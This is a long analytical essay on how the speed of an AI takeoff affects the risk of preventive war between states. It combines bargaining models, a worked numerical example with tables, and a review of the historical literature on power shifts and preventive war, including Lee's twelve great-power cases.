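In the example, a very fast shift can still lead to war. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits and evidence of a programme never appears in time, the declining side attacks on suspicion alone 69 percent of the time. It knows that a programme is possible and what it would lose, and it can strike before finding out whether one exists. A fast shift that nobody foresees does escape attack, but if rivals foresee it, the danger comes earlier, before the shift begins.

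The claim that very fast takeoffs are safer holds only if the takeoff is a surprise as well as short. Anticipation is probably the main threat to that claim, because states that expect a sudden takeoff could act before it starts. People already discuss sudden takeoffs in public, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues propose, relies on states acting in advance.

Krainin's result on delayed shifts implies that a state that knows when a jump will come does best to wait until just before it. Few governments would know the date of a takeoff, so this reason to delay an attack would rarely apply. Suppose that each year there is some chance that the rising side jumps from a one-third chance of victory to certain victory, too fast for anyone to respond. With the same numbers as before, the declining side would do better to attack now if this yearly chance was above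 about 6 percent, even if the rising side handed over all the benefits every year until the jump. If the jump only raised the rising side's chance of victory to two thirds, the yearly chance would have to exceed about 29 percent.

These thresholds depend on the assumption that a war settles the matter permanently. A strike on data centres might only delay a takeoff, because researchers would keep their knowledge and could rebuild. The declining side might then have to attack repeatedly, which would make attacking early less attractive.

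RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines how leaders' expectations of AGI could lead to war. According to Clark's summary of a revised version in *Import AI 430* (2025), the odds of preventive attack are highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop and adopt AGI. This finding does not suggest that the risk falls again when leaders expect extremely rapid change.

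Clark thinks this creates a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Karl Mueller faces a similar problem in his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the American government has little control over such claims, because companies make bold predictions to attract investment.

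The anticipation objection has limits. Burdette and Demelash judge the chance of war low in absolute terms, although they base this on an analysis of three scenarios, not a record of similar cases. Leaders would also have to start a war over something that had not yet happened, based on forecasts that many of their own advisers might reject. A government could easily hear the warnings and do nothing. The risk of war in a very fast takeoff therefore depends mainly on how likely leaders are to foresee the takeoff and trust the forecast.

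Finally, a takeoff can be too fast for the declining side to attack and still leave the rising side plenty of time to do so. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that had completed a sudden takeoff might attack rivals close to repeating it.

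### What a rival can see

In Debs and Monteiro's model, enough transparency prevents one state from attempting a fait accompli and the other from attacking on mere suspicion. Whether this would work for AI depends on how much of an AI programme outsiders can observe.

Satellites can show the size of a data centre. Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory, but governments can track sales and might agree to audits. In her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that tracking computing power and energy use could verify some AI development without intrusive inspections.

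Algorithms and internal models are much harder to observe. A company can copy or hide an algorithm, or disclose only part of it, and its published test results may describe systems well behind its best ones. Spies could fill some of these gaps, but a government may struggle to show others what they found or to be sure they found everything.

The visible parts also tend to change more slowly than the hidden ones. A large data centre takes many months to build, while researchers can install a better algorithm on existing machines in days. If a takeoff came mostly from better algorithms, satellite images might look the same throughout. A rival would know that the leader had enough computing power to start a takeoff, but not whether one was under way. This is close to the dangerous case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the declining side knows that a shift in power is possible and cannot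 rule out that one is happening.

Kreps concludes from this uncertainty that faster progress could make the world safer. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states are likely to misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and faster progress would shorten that period. But her argument assumes that the main governments and companies can follow one another's progress through published evaluations, computing use and similar signs. Without that visibility, faster progress would also leave rivals less time to learn what was happening. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the pace is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security and rapid change makes international crises likely.

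### Civilian and military AI

States could try to create the missing transparency by treaty. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why this is easier for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need enough information to detect cheating, but a state will refuse inspections that reveal too many of its other secrets. How hard it is to meet both requirements depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

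The two political scientists compared 24 weapon technologies and found a different pattern for each combination.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to verification | Warships and aircraft: agreements work with limited inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

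They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" for arms control. Their evidence is qualitative, and they set aside political factors such as the balance of power. Still, the pattern helps explain why nuclear inspections are a poor model for AI. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces, but one checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it.

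In their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone. The same system can manage deliveries or military supplies, and a drone network that monitors crops could scout a battlefield with small changes. They think AI could cut the time such conversions take from months to hours. A state could therefore build military strength behind a civilian programme, and its rivals would have reason to suspect it of doing so even when it was not.

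A treaty that capped the total computing power used to train a model might avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to decide whether the model was military or civilian. They would still need to find hidden data centres and check what was running in known ones, and the cap would restrict valuable civilian work.

Vaynman and Volpe prefer to make military uses of AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and civilian space rockets launched from similar sites. By the 1970s, the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could form a "cartel" that required military AI to carry digital marks, use distinctive hardware or run on separate networks. Companies might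 join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of important markets.

This could reduce suspicion about drones and other weapons. It would do less to show whether a laboratory had started a takeoff, because the early stages might be entirely civilian research. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach milestones at nearly the same time and that no state will gain a massive advantage by being first. They write that nobody could risk making an agreement if cheating could bring a large advantage that a state could use quickly. A very fast takeoff that gave its leader a decisive strategic advantage would meet those conditions.

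## Combining the parts in a worked model

A faster shift in power strengthens the motive to attack but leaves less opportunity to do so. An example with made-up numbers can show how these two effects combine, but it is not a forecast.

### The example

Two countries start out even. Over a takeoff lasting T years, the leader's chance of winning a war rises at a constant rate from 50 to 95 percent. Both sides discount the future by 4 percent a year, and a war would destroy a fraction d of everything they could fight over. The declining side needs L years to react and cannot attack sooner.

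When the declining side is finally ready, the leader's chance of winning has risen to p(L). Krainin's condition for lasting shifts, applied from that moment, implies that the declining side fights if:

(1 − p(L))(1 − d) > 1 − 0.96^(T−L) × 0.95 × (1 − d)

The left side is the share of all future benefits that the declining side can expect from a war, and the right side is the most that the leader can credibly offer it. Rearranging gives:

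d < 1 − 1/[(1 − p(L)) + 0.96^(T−L) × 0.95]

The right side is now the break-even cost, the highest cost of war at which fighting is still worthwhile. A higher break-even cost means a stronger reason to attack.

In a three-year takeoff with a six-month lag, the leader's chance of winning is 57.5 percent when the declining side is ready. Suppose all future benefits are worth 25, as in the earlier examples. If war destroys a fifth of them, fighting is worth 8.5 to the declining side and the best possible offer is worth 7.8, so it attacks. If war destroys a quarter, fighting is worth 8.0 and the best offer is worth 8.9, so the two sides can reach a deal. Fighting and the best offer are worth the same to the declining side when war destroys 22 percent of the benefits.

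| Takeoff duration | Break-even cost with no lag | With a six-month lag | With a one-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 29% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 years | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| 3 years | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| 5 years | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 years | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| 20 years | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The twenty-year figures need a small change to the formula. In takeoffs longer than about twelve years, the leader's last gains are too distant to have much effect on a decision today. The declining side has more reason to fight over what it will lose by some earlier date, so the calculation uses the date that gives that side the strongest reason to fight.

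With no lag, the break-even cost falls steadily as the takeoff gets longer, so the fastest takeoff is the most dangerous. With a six-month lag, the break-even cost starts at zero, rises to a maximum of 22 percent when the takeoff lasts about two and a half years, and then falls. The example's peak at intermediate speeds therefore comes entirely from the lag.

The lag matters even when it is shorter than the takeoff. In a one-year takeoff, a country with a six-month lag still has six months in which to attack. But the leader already has a 72.5 percent chance of winning, so the country would probably lose a war it started.

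The peak is also broad. With a six-month lag, a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits is worth fighting in any takeoff lasting between about sixteen months and just under five years. The break-even cost drops steeply on the fast side, from 17 percent for a one-year takeoff to zero for a six-month one. On the slow side, it reaches zero only when the takeoff lasts well over a decade.

### What moves the peak

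A longer lag lowers the peak and moves it towards slower takeoffs. With a one-month lag, the most dangerous takeoff lasts about a year and the break-even cost is 27 percent. With a one-year lag, it lasts about three and a half years and the break-even cost is 19 percent. With a two-year lag, the figures are about five years and 14 percent. Which speeds count as intermediate therefore depends on how quickly the declining side can react. A government that needs a year to react would not find it worthwhile to start a war that destroyed a fifth of the benefits, whatever the speed of the takeoff.

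Foresight removes the peak, because a government that has prepared for the takeoff can begin with no lag. The first column of the table then applies, and the break-even cost in a six-month takeoff rises from zero to 30 percent. Partial foresight shortens the lag, so a government with a six-month lag that gets five months of warning has an effective lag of one month.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a related conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence runs a significant risk of great-power war unless its adversaries do not realise how important superintelligence is, do not know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. The first two exceptions correspond to a long lag, and the third to a small expected shift in power. Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to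 keep secret, and they note that a state would hardly be racing if nobody believed superintelligence mattered. If they are right, the low risk at the fast end of the curve could easily disappear, because the beliefs that start a race would also alert a rival.

Policymakers' beliefs could still lag behind the evidence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which lowers the risk of preventive war. They think a state would be much more likely to risk war if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. In the example, beliefs would then lag for a long time and catch up suddenly, and the danger would depend on how much of the shift was still to come.

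That in turn depends on the shape of the climb, which may be uneven. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an eighteen-month takeoff in which the first half of the capability gain takes about fifteen months and the second half only three. Suppose the leader's chance of winning also makes half its rise in the last sixth of the takeoff. The declining side then loses less while it prepares. With a six-month lag, the break-even cost in a one-year takeoff rises from 17 to 23 percent, and the peak moves to just under two years. A late surge therefore makes fast takeoffs more dangerous, unless the quiet early months also make rivals notice later.

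The example also assumes that the leader's final advantage is the same at every takeoff speed, which is probably its least realistic assumption. The next table compares it with two alternatives, all with a six-month lag. In one, rivals take back 5 percentage points of the leader's final advantage for every year of takeoff. In the other, that advantage grows by 9 points for every year of takeoff.

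| Takeoff duration | Same total shift | Rivals catch up | Same yearly gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 17% | 15% | 3% |
| 2 years | 22% | 17% | 9% |
| 3 years | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| 5 years | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 10 years | 11% | 0% | not possible |

If rivals catch up, the peak moves to about twenty months, and takeoffs slower than that become much safer. This version best fits the claim that risk is highest at intermediate speeds. If the yearly gain stays the same, the break-even cost rises with duration until the leader is certain to win, after about five and a half years, and slower takeoffs within that range are more dangerous. The shape of the curve therefore depends on whether extra time mostly helps the leader or its rivals.

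Impatience narrows the range further. If leaders discount the future by 20 percent a year instead of 4, the break-even cost peaks at 11 percent when takeoff lasts about thirteen months, and is below 1 percent when it lasts three years.

### Cheap sabotage and nuclear war

Whether a government would attack also depends on how much of the benefits fighting would destroy, compared with the break-even amount. With a six-month lag and a steady climb, an attack that destroyed 10 percent of the benefits would be worthwhile in takeoffs lasting from about eight months to ten and a half years. If it destroyed only 5 percent, the range would be about seven months to thirteen years. Methods of attack that destroy little therefore make all but the very fastest and very slowest takeoffs dangerous.

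These ranges, like the earlier thresholds, assume that an attack settles the contest permanently, but sabotage might not. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme.

The losses from a nuclear war between major powers would exceed the break-even cost at every speed. Even with an instantaneous shift and no lag, the break-even cost would be only 31 percent, and such a war would surely destroy a larger share, so no government in the example would knowingly choose it.

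A government might still choose to risk a catastrophic war. Suppose a limited strike destroys 2 percent of the benefits and has a one-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war that destroys 90 percent. The expected loss is about 20 percent. A government that cared only about the average outcome would launch the strike in a takeoff of two or three years, but not in one of one year or ten. Catastrophic war is therefore possible in the example even though nobody would start one deliberately. Many leaders would hold back because they would give nuclear war more weight than it has in an average. But Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case where the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

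### Causes of war outside the model

The model includes only one cause of war, the commitment problem, and the declining side has full information once its lag ends. It leaves out, for instance, the attacks launched on suspicion in Debs and Monteiro's model, which would add some risk even to very fast takeoffs. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* covers a wider list of causes and how rapid change would affect each.

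| Cause of war | What a rapid takeoff might do |
| --- | --- |
| Commitment problems | A leader who could escape retaliation would have little reason to keep its promises |
| Private information | Governments would have more to hide about what they could already do and what they expected to develop |
| Indivisible issues | New disputes could arise that are hard to split, such as whether anyone may build powerful AI at all |
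| Errors of judgement | Leaders would face unfamiliar situations under stress, with no similar cases to learn from |
| Leaders with interests of their own | Dictators might hope to rule without human support, and elections might be too slow to restrain democratic leaders |
| National pride | People who felt unsafe might become less willing to give up any sovereignty |

Some of these could interact with the commitment problem. Cotton-Barratt's example of private information is a state that thinks it has a technological advantage but cannot demonstrate it on a small scale without losing it, because its adversaries would learn from the demonstration and respond. The state might then go straight to war, or its rivals might provoke it without knowing what it could do. Rendall and colleagues add that each side could be wrong about its own strength if its opponent had secretly broken into its systems.

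He also says that if new technology favoured attackers, even a state that was clearly ahead might strike a rival to stop it from developing something dangerous. And if a technology was expected to make a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, states could have a reason to fight before it arrived.

Cotton-Barratt sorts the dangers into two groups. In the first, which covers cases below the break-even cost, no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone would prefer to keep. In the second, such an arrangement exists but leaders fail to find it, perhaps because they misread their position, hold out for more than they can get, or cannot build trust in an unfamiliar arrangement in time. The model leaves out the second group because it treats every case above the break-even cost as peaceful. If a war would destroy 40 percent of the benefits, there is a wide range of acceptable deals at any speed,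 but diplomats have far less time to find one in a two-year takeoff than in a ten-year one.

These arguments are reasons to think the model understates the danger of fast takeoffs. They are plausible, but they are based on general causes of war, and Cotton-Barratt is cautious about how much they show. He writes that someone who knew nothing about the details might think AI equally likely to cut the risk of war tenfold or to raise it tenfold. AI could lower the risk by supplying trusted inspectors, helping with negotiations and giving leaders better analysis. But he expects the danger to rise before people have tools like these that work well and that both sides trust.

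He therefore thinks a persistent slowdown in AI development would help, although he finds it hard to identify actions that would produce one. He considers a temporary pause riskier, because progress might be more explosive once the pause ended, or some states might continue development in secret. A temporary pause could still be worthwhile if leaders used the time to reach a common understanding of their situation.

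### Years of exposure

Private information, error and pride create some danger of war in every month that a tense situation continues, so their total effect depends on how long the situation lasts.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and does not build up with time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the distinction to the loss of human control over AI. Slower research spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

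Preventive war over a takeoff is closer to a step risk, since it arises from one shift in power and one decision about how to respond. War by accident or misreading is closer to a state risk. A short takeoff leaves fewer years in which such a war could start, which is an argument for speed that doesn't depend on reaction lags.

Sarah Kreps makes a version of this argument in the Kreps and colleagues collection, where she argues for reaching AGI quickly. She starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe because they cannot tell whether its intentions are defensive. She draws a comparison with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's abilities and limits and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects a long approach to AGI to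 produce similar uncertainty, made worse because companies lead the work and may not act as their governments wish.

Kreps also expects the danger to fall once AGI arrives. She imagines governments using it to simulate crises, such as how a blockade might escalate or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. The systems would be separate but could share testing protocols, and even partial agreement about likely consequences would reduce misunderstanding. A faster transition would therefore shorten the dangerous period and start the safer one sooner. The prediction of a safer period is speculative. Governments would have to trust machine forecasts in a crisis, and Kreps concedes that such systems could instead compound mistaken assumptions if leaders treated their output as neutral truth.

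Brundage thinks the pace itself is dangerous. He fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another so quickly that serious fighting begins before anyone can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market fell suddenly. Hotlines and diplomatic channels could be too slow to stop such a war. He also fears preventive war, because he thinks the strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months, as it regularly does among companies, and leaders could believe they had very little time before a point of no return.

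Brundage draws a different lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers reached a fairly stable relationship only after a long period of developing the idea of mutually assured destruction, investing in diplomacy, and finding ways to reassure each other. They set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban crisis had shown the danger of miscalculation. On this reading, the rivals learned to avoid war during the years that Kreps would like to shorten.

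Learning can greatly reduce the risk that a longer takeoff adds. Suppose the chance of war is 4 percent in the first year of a takeoff. If it stays at that level, the total risk is about 12 percent over three years and 34 percent over ten. If it falls by a third each year as governments learn, the totals are about 8 and 11 percent, so the extra seven years add only about 3 percentage points. The argument that a faster takeoff is safer because it shortens exposure is therefore strong only if the danger persists from year to year.

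Kreps and Brundage also have different periods in mind. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was fifteen to thirty years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Halving a thirty-year approach to AGI might leave plenty of time for learning, but halving a three-year one might not. Kreps's dangerous period also comes before AGI, while a takeoff starts at about the time AGI arrives. Her argument is therefore mostly about reaching AGI sooner, and it applies to the speed of takeoff only if the same uncertainty continues through the takeoff.

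The editors of the collection think the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask a more general question, which is whether faster technological development makes a catastrophe caused by technology more likely. In one version of their model, the danger per year is proportional to the speed of development raised to some power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. Acceleration therefore lowers the total risk if ζ is less than 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is greater than 1.

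This result leaves out government responses. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that weighs safety sensibly against consumption, acceleration lowers total risk under a wider range of conditions, because greater danger prompts more spending on safety. They stress that other plausible models might not behave this way. A summary of the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describes the growth rate that minimises risk as typically positive and possibly high. Their single sensible planner is a poor fit for rivals on the edge of war, since each may put relative power ahead of shared safety. But the exponent still gives a clear way to compare Kreps and Brundage, because Kreps's case holds only if the yearly danger rises less than in proportion to speed, and Brundage's only if it rises more.

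Adding the exponent to the worked example requires converting the break-even costs into probabilities. Suppose the declining side's estimate of the cost of a war is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. The chance of a deliberate preventive attack is then the chance that this estimate is below the break-even cost. Wars from all other causes occur at a rate of 1 percent a year in a ten-year takeoff. The last three columns show the total risk from both sources if that rate stays the same at every speed (ζ = 0), doubles when speed doubles (ζ = 1), or quadruples when speed doubles (ζ = 2). The reaction lag is six months, and the danger accumulates continuously.

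| Takeoff duration | Preventive attack alone | Total, ζ = 0 | Total, ζ = 1 | Total, ζ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0% | under 1% | 10% | 86% |
| 1 year | 18% | 18% | 26% | 70% |
| 2 years | 30% | 31% | 37% | 57% |
| 3 years | 30% | 32% | 37% | 50% |
| 5 years | 24% | 28% | 31% | 38% |
| 10 years | 2% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 20 years | 0% | 18% | 10% | 5% |

With ζ at 0 or 1, total risk is still highest for takeoffs lasting two or three years. When the yearly danger does not depend on speed, the risk rises again for the slowest takeoffs, because a twenty-year takeoff has more years of exposure than a ten-year one. With ζ at 2, the peak disappears and the fastest takeoff is by far the most dangerous.

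The last column implies a 28 percent chance of war every month in a six-month takeoff, which is hard to believe even in a severe crisis. A milder version could still remove the peak, and nobody has measured how the danger of accidental war changes with the speed of technological progress. Foresight also matters in every column. If the declining side had no lag, the chance of a preventive attack in a six-month takeoff would be about 50 percent instead of zero, and even in the column most favourable to speed, the risk would fall steadily as the takeoff lengthened from six months to ten years.

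## What the history of power shifts and preventive war shows

The peak in the worked model depends on invented values for the reaction lag, the cost of war and the size of the shift. Political scientists have tested parts of the same argument on past wars, and a few have asked directly whether faster shifts are more dangerous.

### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958. According to P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, he pictured the world as a pyramid, with one dominant country at the top and other great powers just below it that benefit less from the international order. Countries grow at different rates, so their positions change. In his theory, war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant country, because it then has a reason to overturn the existing order and the strength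 to try. Organski was arguing against the older view that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), which traces major wars to the difference in growth rates between the dominant country and its challenger. Among the leading contenders, they found wars only where one side was overtaking the other, but about half of overtakings passed peacefully. Lemke (2002) found that parity and dissatisfaction also go together with war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, though more strongly in some regions than others.

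Organski suggested that a rapid rise might make the challenger more willing to fight. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks the effect on the stronger state, which sees its lead shrinking, matters more than the effect on the challenger (*Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, 1987).

The theory has trouble explaining why the challenger would start the war. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, points out that a rising state has much to gain by waiting. Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, argue that grievances should not build up, because a rising state can press for a little more each year as it grows, and the others can see the shift coming and concede. Kim and Morrow also see nothing special about parity. A predictable shift that takes the rising state to 70 percent of its rival's strength should affect its demands in the same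 way as a shift to 100 or 130 percent.

In Kim and Morrow's own model, a rising state is less willing to fight the faster it is growing, because it gains more by waiting. This result holds for typical values in the model but can fail if the state is very satisfied or very dissatisfied with the status quo. Other things that make a rising state readier for war are tolerance for risk, dislike of the status quo, and an expectation that war will do it little damage.

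A faster power shift may therefore make the rising side more patient and the declining side more eager to fight. A study that records only whether a war broke out, not who started it, would mix the two effects.

### Statistical tests of speed and expectations

The most direct test of whether the speed of a power shift affects the risk of war is a student thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009). It uses more than 571,000 observations of pairs of countries between 1821 and 2001 to estimate how the rate of change in their relative power affected the outbreak of war. Fogg measured power with a standard index of national capabilities and accounted for how much the two countries mattered to each other. Faster shifts were associated with a higher probability of war. He also found that the rising side does not usually provoke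 the war.

Fogg considered whether slow transitions might be worse, because they keep two countries near parity for longer and give them more occasions to fight. His result suggests that, at the speeds of the past two centuries, faster transitions were more dangerous despite being shorter. But wars are rare, and the same pairs of countries recur throughout his data, so the evidence is weaker than the number of observations would suggest. He also reports only that risk rises with speed, which is compatible with risk either continuing to rise or falling again beyond the range he could observe.

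Most statistical studies measure the power countries had, but the motive for preventive war depends on the power leaders expect a rival to have. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to fix this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a model that predicts each country's future power and used its predictions as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. The better a country's expected chance of winning a future war, the more likely another country was to attack it. This is good evidence that the preventive motive matters, but it concerns how strong the rival will become much more than how quickly.

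An earlier study, Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), found that the motive is often present when countries fight but has no consistent effect on the probability of war. The two studies may disagree because Bell and Johnson developed a new measure of the motive.

*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) extended Lemke's study of pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and found that war is more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt. The article also shows theoretically that the most dangerous power shifts are those that are less probable but more extreme. This result is more relevant to AI, since many governments probably see superintelligence as such a shift, but the article uses historical data to test only the effect of interest rates.

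Researchers also disagree about how common preventive wars are. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a legal study of 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, estimates that 29 percent were preemptive, preventive or both. In *The Past and Future of War*, Richard Ned Lebow concludes from his own data on wars since 1648 that rising and dominant powers seldom fight mainly for security and far more often fight for standing. He finds no support for power transition theory or for rationalist theories such as Fearon's.

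Much of this disagreement is about classification, because most wars have several causes. *Was the first world war a preventive war?* applies a strict test, under which a war counts as preventive only if the preventive motive was its main cause and any others were clearly secondary. In *Preventive War* (2011), Levy writes that he cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive would have been sufficient by itself, and he prefers to treat it as one contributing cause. A contributing motive can still greatly raise the risk of war.

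For questions about AI, a more serious weakness of the statistics is that they largely miss the historical shifts that most resemble a fast takeoff. Levy distinguishes gradual shifts, which show up in figures for armies, economies and populations, from sudden steps in military strength. His examples of steps that gave rivals a reason to attack include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Iraqi nuclear programme. The standard index of national capabilities captures neither adequately, so studies based on it mostly measure slow economic and military growth.

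### What makes a declining state attack

Levy's 1987 article lists four expectations that make leaders more likely to favour preventive war: that their military position will decline quickly, that they will end up far behind, that a later war is likely, and that they can win now with acceptable losses. Leaders' attitude to risk, the political influence of the armed forces, and leaders' political insecurity at home also matter.

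In 2011 he gave two reasons why the speed of a shift might matter in itself. Leaders rarely know how far a rival will rise, so they may take a rapid rise as a sign of a large one. A rapid shift also leaves less time for the alternatives that Van Evera discusses, such as rearming, finding allies and negotiating.

The second reason supports part of the middle-speed claim in a way the worked model leaves out. Alternatives to war usually take longer than an attack. A government might need five years to build a competitive AI industry and a year to negotiate a treaty, but only a few months to prepare a strike on data centres. If a takeoff lasted ten years, the government could try all three. If it lasted nine months, the government might have time only for the strike, and if it lasted two weeks, there would be no time for any of them.

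Levy's work also suggests that the motive is strongest at middling odds of victory. Weak states seldom attack rivals that are already stronger, since they would probably lose, though he regards Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. A state with overwhelming superiority has little reason to hurry, because a small rival's growth does not yet threaten it.

Several things can weaken the motive for preventive war. Leaders worry less about a shift they think is temporary, which Levy considers the main reason Britain appeased Germany in the 1930s. They also worry less if they can find allies, which is easier when there are several great powers than when there are two. Democracies may also be more cautious. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this goes too far,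 but finds it plausible that elections discourage such wars, because a war hurts leaders politically at once, while they can leave the effects of decline to their successors. However, he also cites psychological research showing that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which may make leaders of a declining state more willing to risk war.

States need a motive to attack as well as an opportunity. Scholars often cite Lebow's 1984 article "Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?" in debates about preventive war, but Levy objects that Lebow mostly compared cases in which a state had a favourable military balance, and paid less attention to whether it feared decline. Germany illustrates the difference. In 1905 it had an excellent chance to attack, because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but Germany did not attack.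 It went to war in 1914, when its chances were worse but its leaders feared how strong Russia would become.

### Twelve shifts between great powers

Lee tried to explain why some declining states attack and others do not. He studied twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 whose relative economic output changed by at least 20 percent over roughly a decade. He did not choose the pairs by whether the shift led to war, which is an advantage over many earlier studies.

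Lee's explanation is military strategy. A state with a manoeuvre strategy plans to get around or through the enemy's defences and paralyse its army, as Germany did to France in 1940. A state with an attrition strategy plans to wear the enemy down in a series of battles. Lee gives three reasons why a manoeuvre strategy makes preventive war more likely. First, it offers a quick victory with few losses. Second, it will probably stop working once the rival has enough troops to cover its weak points, so the declining state loses a workable plan as well as relative strength. Third, it relies on deception, so the rising state underestimates the danger and offers too little in negotiations.

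| Declining and rising state | Period | Declining state's strategy | Who started the war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France and Germany | 1860–1870 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Japan and Russia | 1880–1904 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Germany and Russia | 1890–1914 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Germany and the Soviet Union | 1925–1941 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
| Japan and the United States | 1933–1941 | Manoeuvre | Declining state |
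| Austria and Russia | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Declining state |
| France and Germany | 1880–1914 | Attrition | Rising state |
| Britain and Germany | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Rising state |
| France and Germany | 1929–1939 | Attrition | Rising state |
| Britain and Germany | 1925–1939 | Attrition | Rising state |
| Britain and the United States | 1860–1914 | Attrition | No war |
| Russia and Germany | 1870–1890 | Attrition | No war |

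Lee predicts that declining states with a manoeuvre strategy will attack, and all five did. He also predicts that shifts will pass peacefully when the declining state has only an attrition strategy, but this was wrong in five of seven cases. His theory is therefore right in seven of the twelve cases, which he calls a large majority. He estimates that random guesses would be right in about three, and power transition theory is right in two.

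The pattern for manoeuvre strategies fits the worked model, in which the expected cost of fighting matters at least as much as the speed of the shift. But a government that wants a war may look for a plan that makes one possible, so the decision to fight could partly determine the strategy. Lee replies that states cannot get a good plan just by wanting one, since otherwise nobody would ever fight a war of attrition. That is a fair point, but wanting a war could still have some influence on the strategy.

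The sample is also effectively smaller than twelve, because the ten pairs that went to war fought in only four wars. Four of those pairs belong to the First World War and four to the Second. Some of Lee's classifications are also debatable. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) treats both Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states, whose decision to fight is hard to explain with Fearon's and Powell's theories. Lee counts Japan as declining relative to the United States, and Germany as declining relative to the Soviet Union but rising relative to Britain and France.

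Lee's dates are not a sound test of the effect of speed, because whenever a pair went to war, Lee's period ends in the year the war began, so a war makes the period shorter. The declining state attacked three times in the five pairs whose periods lasted sixteen years or less, and three times in the seven whose periods lasted twenty years or more. Using the higher rate in the first group as evidence that shorter shifts are more dangerous would therefore be circular.

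### Individual cases

In 1914 German leaders were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought without France. They feared that by 1917, when Russia was due to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways, they might lose a war against both countries. This gave them a window of about three years. The chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had said in 1912: "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better." Germany's war plan was also meant to defeat France quickly, which made the likely losses seem acceptable.

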